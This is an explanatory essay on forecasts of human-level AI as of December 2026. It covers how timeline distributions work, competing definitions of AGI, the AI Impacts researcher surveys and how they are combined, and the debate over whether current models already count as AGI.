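# Human-level AI by 2032: what the forecasts say and why the dates are disputed

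## What a forecast date claims, and where AI stands in December 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across cognitive work in general, not only at one task such as chess or translation. Many forecasts, and some plans, assume it will arrive between 2025 and 2032. As of December 2026, the years still in dispute are 2027 to 2032.

The forecasts are far apart. In spring 2026, the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a median of 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). LEAP is a standing survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, about 1,900 people have answered the question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The median answer was 15 April 2030 in a reading taken on or after 10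 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65%. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025.

These dates are for different events. LEAP's experts forecast when a product on the market would outperform nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation, at no more than five times their cost. The Metaculus question requires only that someone has devised, tested and announced a first system. Lifland and colleagues mean AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Their milestone requires more skill than LEAP's, yet they give it the earlier date. The gap must therefore come partly from disagreement about what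 will happen, not just from different definitions.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other milestones that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, under the heading "Time Until What?" They range from the development of a system with particular abilities, through its effects in the physical world and the moment when AI takes over AI research, to the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These milestones could be years apart.

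### A timeline is a distribution

A timeline, as forecasters use the word, is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches some defined milestone. The single year that appears in a headline is one number taken from that distribution, usually the median, which is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance. An invented example shows how much the one number leaves out. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster spreads her belief about AGI like this:

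| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 15% | 27% |
| 2029 | 10% | 37% |
| 2030 | 8% | 45% |
| 2031 | 6% | 51% |
| 2032 | 4% | 55% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 17% | 72% |
| After 2040, or never | 28% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% late in 2031, so her median year is 2031. But she gives 28% to a date after 2040 or to no arrival at all, slightly more than she gives to 2027 and 2028 together. Her most likely single year, or mode, is 2028, though she thinks AGI is much more likely not to arrive that year. Such forecasts are typically lopsided because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now, but there is no limit to how late it could arrive.

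Suppose that 2027 and 2028 pass without AGI, and that she learns nothing else relevant. She removes the first two rows and scales the remaining 73% up to 100%. If she spreads the 2033 to 2040 row evenly over its years, her median moves to the end of 2036, and her probability for a date after 2040 (or never) rises from 28% to 38%. Her median has moved five years later in two years, although she has not changed her mind about anything. Real forecasters do learn things in two years, but a forecaster who gives a later date is not necessarily admitting a mistake.

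Real timelines look much like the invented one. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord discussed a forecast for TED-AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's most likely year was then 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. His median was 2030, and his 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord divided the probability by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Planning only for the next term because it has the largest share would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

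Ord advises most people to hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people disagree so much and many of them are individually so unsure. His own median was 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred, for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He also thinks some of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. On the invented figures above, one person can truthfully warn that AGI has a better than one in four chance of arriving within about two years, while another truthfully replies that it will probably take longer.

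The advice to keep forecasts broad has limits, because evidence can and should narrow a distribution. Eight months after Ord's essay, Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave TED-AI at least a 35% chance before 2028, while Kokotajlo's earlier curve gave it 27% by the curve's peak in 2028. A forecast should therefore include the date it was made as well as the date it names.

A forecast date also needs its conditions stated. LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts for automated AI research assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. These conditions can change a forecast considerably. If a forecaster thinks a condition is 80% likely to hold, and gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some year if it does, her forecast implies only a 40% chance that the condition holds and AGI arrives by that year.

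### Medians, likely years, scenarios and promises

Confusing the median with the mode has already produced misleading news reports. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the articles had compared the group's old most likely year with a newer figure of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Measuring the change from 2027, which was his most likely year and not his median, overstates it by about a year.

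The newer figure in most of those articles was not a usual median either. Forecasters whose model has many uncertain inputs can run it thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and take the median result, or they can run it once with every input set to its median. The two answers can differ considerably. If AGI needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of coming by 2030, a single run at the medians gives 2030, but the chance that both will have come by then is only 25%.

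A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, so that readers can see how the parts might fit together. *AI 2027* is the best-known example. One of its contributors explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (April 2025) that the team kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the most likely year, although his median had moved to 2028 and other team members had later medians. He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that only a fifth of the possible courses are faster. Detail makes a scenario easier to argue with, because critics can point to the step they reject. It also makes the scenario less probable, because every added step must also come true. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance, given the ones before, have about a 35% chance of all coming true.

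Finally, a promise expresses an intention. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Altman knows things about OpenAI's plans that outsiders do not, so his statement is evidence. But he also has investors to persuade and staff to direct, and he attached no probability to the date. The word "legitimate" is also too vague to establish in advance what would count as keeping the promise.

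People who hear only a year tend to miss all of these distinctions. Ord remarked that most of them treat it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened.

### Doing the work, whatever happens inside

The milestones in this field mostly concern what a system does. They are based on functional equivalence, which means doing a person's work to the same standard, whatever happens inside the system. A machine that keeps a firm's books is functionally equivalent to a competent bookkeeper if its accounts are as correct, prompt and usable as hers, even in a month when a supplier goes bankrupt and nobody has written down what to do. The machine does not have to experience anything or reach its totals by the steps a person would use.

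There are two reasons for leaving consciousness and human-like thinking aside. First, there is no agreed test for consciousness, so a forecast of conscious AI could not be scored. Second, the consequences people want to plan for, such as lost jobs, faster science or a loss of human control, depend on what the systems can do, whether or not they have an inner life. Consciousness still matters to what people may owe such a system, but that is a separate question from when the system arrives.

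Functional equivalence is a more demanding standard than it may sound, because most jobs require a person to get better at them over months, and an equivalent system has to do this too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defines his own milestone as AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Ord and Wiblin, 2026), Ord compared a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who still has to apply for entry-level jobs because they lack practical experience and colleagues' trust. Such a system would not yet be functionally equivalent to a senior partner in a law firm.

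A model's inner workings are still useful, but only as evidence of how it will perform. If a model passes an exam because its training data contained the answers, the pass is a poor guide to how well it will do everyday work. An evaluator who discovers this should lower the forecast, even though the criterion refers only to performance.

The threshold for AGI remains vague, and this now has practical effects. Ord compared AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning their route from below can usefully talk about being inside it, but once the mist begins to thicken around them, they cannot agree on when they entered. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing AI already counted as AGI. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman declared that AGI was here when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. Brockman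 and the median LEAP expert, whose date was 2050, were very likely applying different tests.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The leading systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are large language models. These programs take instructions in ordinary language and respond with text, code or actions on a computer.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and so picks up language, facts and some ability to reason. Reinforcement learning usually follows. In this stage the model attempts problems repeatedly, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Compute is the amount of calculation, done on specialised chips, used to train or run a model. An agent is a model with software that lets it work towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a web browser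 and checking its results as it goes.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counted four drivers of recent progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, the software that turns models into agents, and test-time compute, which is the extra calculation a model does while answering a problem. In March 2025 he had argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and by October 2026 none had failed.

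Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but not reliably. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of about three hours with an 80% success rate. Outside programming, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an agent that fills in online forms, updates customer records, analyses scientific data and installs and tests software. The agent scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

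AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics. In 2026, for example, an AI system disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ord, who is not a proponent of short timelines, was impressed that the disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related.

Models have done less well at ordinary professional work than at mathematics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Performance is also uneven within technical work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in the mathematical part of Epoch's index of abilities but trailed Claude Fable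 5.1 in software engineering.

Part of the explanation is how reinforcement learning works. A computer can check a proof or run a program at once, so a model can practise on such problems an enormous number of times. Most work can't be checked this way. Ord gives the example of an AI learning to run a profitable café by the same method, which would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, also contribute. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that they tend to include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models towards the benchmarks. Forecasters will therefore see AGI as close if they look mainly at proofs and programs, but have reason to see it as further off if they look at office work.

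### The order in which to judge a date

A sensible assessment of any date for AGI begins with the definition, because forecasts are comparable only if they refer to the same milestone. The next step is to look at opinion, in the form of surveys, forecasting platforms and statements by company leaders. Opinion is the easiest evidence to gather, but it does not show whether the people who hold it have good reasons. Those reasons have to come from measured trends in what AI can do, and then from models of how the trends might bend if AI speeds up its own development. Both have to be weighed against the obstacles, including shortages of chips, power, data and money, and the kinds of work that AI still does badly. The forecasters' track records help to decide how much weight each of them deserves. A probability distribution is fit to use in a decision only after these steps, and the decision may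 depend less on the median than on how much probability lies at the two ends.

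## Fixing what would count as human-level AI

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes two proposed tests for human-level AI. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, and "play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". The later "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Both tests combine thinking with manual work, and neither specifies how cheaply or reliably the machine must perform.

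The best-known current forecasts use eight newer definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) come from surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Two more come from Metaculus questions, one on "weakly general" AI and a harder one on general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the definition for its LEAP panel, and the AI Futures Project wrote those for Automated Coder (AC), Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and TED-AI.

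| Milestone | What has to be true | Physical work | Cost | Reliability | Actual use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes, on the wording | Below human cost | Only "better" | Not needed | Nobody named |
| FAOL | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply | Yes, on the wording | Below human cost | Only "better" | Not needed | Nobody named |
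| Metaculus, weakly general | One system passes a basic Turing test, a pronoun-puzzle test and a school mathematics exam, and learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | No | No limit | Pass marks | Not needed | Metaculus, under the question's rules |
| Metaculus, general | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a broad knowledge test and a programming test, and assembles a model car | Yes, the car | No limit | Pass marks | Not needed, but needs a public announcement | A demonstration, the developers' credible statement or a committee vote |
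| LEAP | A system beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Up to five times human cost | No error rate | Must be on sale | A majority of the panel |
| AC | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | No | 5% of the company's compute | Counts only through productivity | A hypothetical choice | Nobody named |
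| SAR | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | No | 1% of compute for research judgement, 5% for coding | Counts only through productivity | A hypothetical choice | Nobody named |
| TED-AI | AI equals or beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | A limit on compute, not on price | No error rate | Not needed | Nobody named |

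None of the eight definitions sets a limit on serious errors. Under LEAP's definition, a system that beat a very good accountant on 19 tasks in 20 but fabricated a tax return on the twentieth could still pass, even though no employer would leave it unsupervised.

A company could reach AC and go on hiring engineers. In its footnotes, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares a company that has coding AI and no human coders with the same company that has human coders and no AI. AC arrives when the two would work equally fast, but people and AI together might still outdo either alone. The AI Futures Project now describes AC as the point where the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers" than give up AI for coding, but this is a preference, and the company need not fire anyone. One reader of the project's blog pointed out that labour law makes layoffs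 a bad signal anyway, and suggested watching for when spending on AI approaches the payroll for engineers.

Another reader objected that "virtually all cognitive tasks" has no number attached. The 2025 footnotes give one for TED-AI. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not automate them all at once, but it must be able to automate any tenth of them using half the country's AI compute. This test leaves out the comparison with top experts, so a system that did nearly every remote job about as well as the people who now hold it would seem to pass, even though it would fall well short of the headline definition.

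LEAP's definition is similarly inconsistent. The panel's question sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panellists also forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100.

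### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The 1,714 who answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 50% chance by 2047. A separate group of 774 answered about full automation of labor (FAOL), and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, and Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know why.

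*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found the gap in the raw answers too, so it does not come only from the survey team's method of fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. Among people asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The exact figure of 2116 is less certain, because half of the FAOL group were not asked about anything more than 50 years ahead, and their part of the curve after 2073 is extrapolated.

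The questions also differed in that only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so perhaps the FAOL group were allowing for a catastrophe. In Adamczewski's figures, people asked about a date 20 years ahead gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% and FAOL 12.3%. If disruption explained the whole difference, respondents would have had to see a roughly 65% chance of an event within 20 years that was bad enough to halt automation. Some may have thought so, but it is hard to believe that the typical AI researcher did.

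Grace and colleagues also suggest that people pictured manual work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey contains some evidence against this. Respondents in the FAOL group were invited to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. This suggests that most of them were not thinking of manual workers such as plumbers and electricians. Others may have been thinking about when firms would actually replace people, although both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* raises the possibility that respondents imagined people continuing in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines became better at every task. But the instructions were to ignore work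 in which being human is itself the advantage, so this explanation also assumes that respondents overlooked the instructions.

A more likely explanation is that "task" made respondents think of something short and well specified, while "occupation" made them think of responsibility, judgement and dealing with whatever comes up. The same pattern appears within AI research. Respondents expected AI to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in about 19 years, but they expected the job of AI researcher to be fully automated later than any of the 39 tasks in the survey. The lead-in questions may have added to the effect, because the FAOL group had just considered surgeons and AI researchers and had tried to think of the hardest job of all. An experiment that swapped the lead-in questions could separate the two influences.

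Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the earlier one, for HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. He recommends merging the two sets of answers, which yields a median of 2073. Merging stops writers from choosing the date they like, but if respondents took the questions to mean different things, the merged date doesn't correspond to any particular event. Printing both dates with their wording is safer. Even careful writers sometimes change the wording. 80,000 Hours describes HLMI as AI that does every task better *or* more cheaply than people, where the survey said better *and* more cheaply, so its description would include a machine that is cheaper than people but no better.

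### GPT-6.2 Astra against the eight definitions

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a successor to a model that Greg Brockman called AGI when it was released. It does not meet HLMI or FAOL. Both definitions cover all work, so a single counterexample is enough to rule the model out, and Hong's trial at Epoch AI found several. The trial is also strong evidence that the model fails LEAP's definition and TED-AI, but it is not conclusive, because the tasks came from a single research group and both definitions allow some failures.

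The weakly general Metaculus question requires a single system to meet four requirements. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a tally by Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, in which older OpenAI models had already met three of them. GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 the mathematics exam, which left only the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. GPT-6.2 Astra would very probably pass the same three, but it cannot be scored on the question without a qualifying run at the game. The harder Metaculus question needs a robot. A language model can explain how to assemble a model car, but testing whether it can assemble one would require connecting it to mechanical hands. In one 2026 listing, Metaculus forecasters put the two milestones more than three years apart.

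Outsiders cannot test whether an AI has reached AC or SAR. Even OpenAI would have trouble, because a direct test would require it to work without its engineers for a few months and compare the results with those of a company that had engineers but no AI.

### Scoring general ability directly

Another approach is to measure an AI's cognitive abilities rather than the work it can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. It uses ten categories, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories,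 retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. An AI is tested on tasks in each category, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI.

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Much of the gain came from reasoning, which rose from 0 to 7 points out of 10, and from mathematics and hearing, which rose by 6 points each. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, meaning they could not learn something new and remember it weeks later, as an employee can.

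The criticism centres on GPT-5's zero for memory storage. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that under equal weighting, a system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage still earns nine points towards AGI from its speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero.

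This criticism is a reason not to use the score to measure progress, but it doesn't affect the threshold, since a system can reach 100% only by passing everything. A straight line through the two results would reach 100% in about 2029, but the memory storage score did not change between the two models, and the line gives no indication of when it will.

The score also differs from functional equivalence. Hendrycks and colleagues try to measure each underlying ability, and they distrust tasks that a system could solve by compensating for a weakness. An AI that cannot form lasting memories might rely on notes to do a job as well as a person. It would be functionally equivalent to that person but could still lose points for memory. Conversely, an AI could score 100% and still be unable to do the work of a surgeon or tax lawyer, because the standard is a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues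 say that they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that the score does not directly predict automation. A date for reaching 100% on their scale would therefore not be a date for LEAP's milestone or for TED-AI.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, the authors' university, sets out their reasoning. They reject requirements that no human meets, such as perfection or mastery of every field. They also don't require a human-like brain or a body, noting that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They then consider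 evidence in tiers, much as people judge one another. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 study judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. They think leading models have reached both tiers. They don't require a further tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, because few people ever reach it.

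Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this confuses high scores with flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, the term's original meaning. They add that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people. The birds succeeded even with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people in general.

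The pigeons alone do not refute a claim that is only about performance. The reply has a stronger example, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement and the models gave confident answers. An editor who relied on the models would eventually notice the difference in the work. The reply is weaker on mathematics, where it attributes AI's solutions to open problems to fast searching and recombination of known techniques. That description fits poorly with the unexpected connection behind the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

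Most of the remaining disagreement is about the threshold. Chen and colleagues compare AI with what a single person can do. They regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of intelligence rather than parts of it, but employers care about those results. A reader could accept their whole argument and still expect LEAP's milestone in the 2040s, so the claim that AGI is here is no reason to move a forecast about jobs earlier.

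### How loose definitions go wrong

A specific test can still fail if machines can pass it without having the ability it was meant to measure. Researchers designed the pronoun puzzles in the weakly general Metaculus question to require common sense. By Mollick's count, they were passed by GPT-3, a 2020 model that nobody would have trusted to run an office. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting its judges' credulity. 80,000 Hours argues that the harder Metaculus question is too strict in one way and too loose in another. Slow progress in robotics could delay the date long after AI can do remote jobs, but the question doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. A system might therefore meet every condition and still be unable to do most remote work.

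A forecast can't be graded without a test for whether it came true. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) contains nine forecasts that its authors plan to grade in 2027. One is that an agent will fail half as often on new tasks after working for customers for a month, with no upgrade to the underlying model. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition, probability or judge. Its deadline is also uncertain. The State of AI Report came out on 8 October 2026, and if the next edition appears in the same month, the graders will have to decide with nearly three months of 2027 left.

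In earlier editions, a forecast that the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion was clearly a miss, because the company was worth about $165 billion. A forecast that AI agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery" was graded "partial", because observers disagreed about how significant the reported discoveries were. A forecast of "AGI" will be even harder to grade than one that depends on the word "meaningful".

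Other people sometimes make a vague prediction more precise after it has been made. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, then tries to restate the company's forecast of "powerful AI" precisely enough that it can be proved true or false. Such restatements are useful, but the forecaster can always disown them.

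Summaries add another problem when they combine forecasts of different milestones. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots 15 forecasts on one chart, defining the milestone as machines being able to do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. Its author admits that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters. The chart includes Metaculus, for example, although its general AI question includes the model car, a physical task. The chart is a fair guide to whether particular forecasters have moved earlier or later, since each is compared with their own past views, but a poor guide to how far apart two of them are.

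### A checklist for a gradable definition

A forecast of human-level AI is ready for grading when a stranger could settle it without telephoning the forecaster. The definition should answer these questions:

1. Which work does it cover, and does that include physical work?
2. Whom must the AI match: a typical worker, a very good one or the best in the world? Human performance may itself change with AI, so the comparison needs a year.
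3. On what share of tasks must it succeed, and how many serious errors may it make?
4. What may it cost, and how much human help may it have?
5. Must one system do everything, or may different systems pass different parts?
6. Is it enough that someone could build the system, or must it be demonstrated, on sale or in use?
7. What is the exact deadline, and does the forecast depend on anything else, such as the absence of a deliberate slowdown?
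8. Who decides, on what evidence, and what happens if nobody runs the test?

"AGI 2027" could become something like this: "There is a 30% chance that, by 31 December 2027, one AI system on general sale will complete at least 90% of 500 paid projects, drawn at random from 50 desk occupations, at least as well as an experienced professional working in 2025. Reviewers will judge the work without knowing who did it. The system must work without help after the initial brief, cost no more than the professional, and make a seriously harmful error in no more than 1% of projects. A named panel will publish the result by 31 March 2028, and if nobody runs the trial the forecast is void." The 30% is a placeholder. The trial would be expensive, and it would not test whether the system can learn on the job unless some of the projects lasted for months.

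## Reading surveys and expert panels

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, in almost the same words each time. This consistency makes the series useful, because a change in the date cannot come from a change in the definition. The date itself is less reliable, largely because of how people respond to the questions and how AI Impacts combines the answers.

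### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues, which are mostly conferences. The 2022 survey covered two of them, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and invited about 20,000 authors, everyone whose contact details it could find. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes how the team tried to get a fair sample. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the team sent many reminders, and respondents received $50. Before the launch, test respondents talked through what they thought each question meant.

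Nobody answers the whole questionnaire, because the team assigns most questions at random to a fraction of the respondents. This is why only 1,714 people gave a date for HLMI in 2023. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, though critics have sometimes taken low counts like the 2023 one to mean that respondents skipped questions.

Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed-probability questions). They asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed-year questions). The two halves gave very different forecasts, although someone with a settled view would give the same forecast either way. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated, the median fixed-probability respondent put the 50% point 20 years away. The median fixed-year respondent gave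 HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

The wording matters just as much for dates near 2032. In October 2023, the median respondent in the fixed-year group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. The fixed-probability group was not asked about that date, but its median answers were five years for a 10% chance and twenty years for a 50% chance. A straight line between those points gives about 23% at ten years, more than twice the fixed-year group's figure, even though the two groups were random halves of the same population.

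One possible reason is that a fixed-year question allows an answer of zero. At least 15% of the fixed-year group gave HLMI no chance within ten years. People in the fixed-probability group had to name the year when the chance would reach 10%, and about 85% of them named one within twenty years. AI Impacts therefore asks both kinds of question and combines the results. This is better than picking one, but the combined date is right only if the two kinds of question err by similar amounts in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they do.

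To get a single date, the team first fits each person's three answers with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. The curve has two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. The team chooses the curve that minimises the sum of the squared errors in probability, and this curve sometimes misses one of the answers by a wide margin. Adamczewski shows a case in which a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When he refitted the data with curves that match all three answers, the combined forecast hardly changed.

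The averaging makes more difference to the published date. For each calendar year, the team averages the probabilities from all respondents' curves, and the published date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few people enter enormous numbers. The mean number of years respondents gave for a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) was about 784,000.

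Averaging probabilities also has a drawback, since it gives a confident minority a lot of influence over the early years. If three people give a milestone chances of 5%, 10% and 90% by 2032, the average is 35%, although two of the three think it very unlikely. The median is 10%, and it would stay there however sure the third person became. The real answers follow the same pattern, with the fixed-year group giving HLMI within ten years an average chance of 18% and a median of 10%. Adamczewski uses medians in his reanalysis, but says he has very little confidence that they are an improvement.

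The averaged curve from 2023 gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The narrow band around the curve in Grace and colleagues' graph shows how precisely a sample of that size measures the average, not how closely researchers agree. Adamczewski notes that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph. When he pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. He recommends quoting two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% years, and never the median year alone.

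### From 2061 to 2047, and earlier again

| Survey | Respondents | Year in which HLMI reaches a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

All three dates assume that science continues without major disruption. The 2022 figure is also quoted as 2059, the year given in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), an early summary of the results by AI Impacts. AI Impacts acknowledged there that its headline was biased because it left out the answers about full automation of labour, a question that had produced much later dates in 2016.

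Those later dates have moved earlier too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, gives a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation. By 2023, the median answer to the fixed-probability version was 70 years.

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than one year. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wider sample does not explain the jump, because authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML. The mix of question types does not explain it either, because even the fixed-year group, which gives later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast a year earlier.

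Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less than those for HLMI. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 forecast when AI would be able to do the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and on average the dates moved one year earlier. Eleven of the 32 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that appeared in all the surveys, 15 had later dates than in 2016. If researchers had revised their HLMI forecasts by working through what machines would need to learn, the revision should have shown up in the task forecasts. Distant dates do tend to move by more years than near ones, but the HLMI forecast also changed more in proportion. The expected time until HLMI fell by about a third, while one year was a much smaller share of the time expected for most tasks, which were about a decade away or less. The jump looks more like a change in researchers' general impression of the field after a startling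 year. That impression may be correct, but it is weaker evidence than a revised analysis would be.

AI Impacts ran the most recent survey in the series in 2024, with 1,580 respondents, but did not release the results until 2026, so even the newest answers are two years old. The headline of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* includes the phrase "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates have moved earlier again.

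### Who answers

When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results on an online forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader doubted that a survey with a 15% response rate was worth much. The reader argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI's risks, so they may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had.

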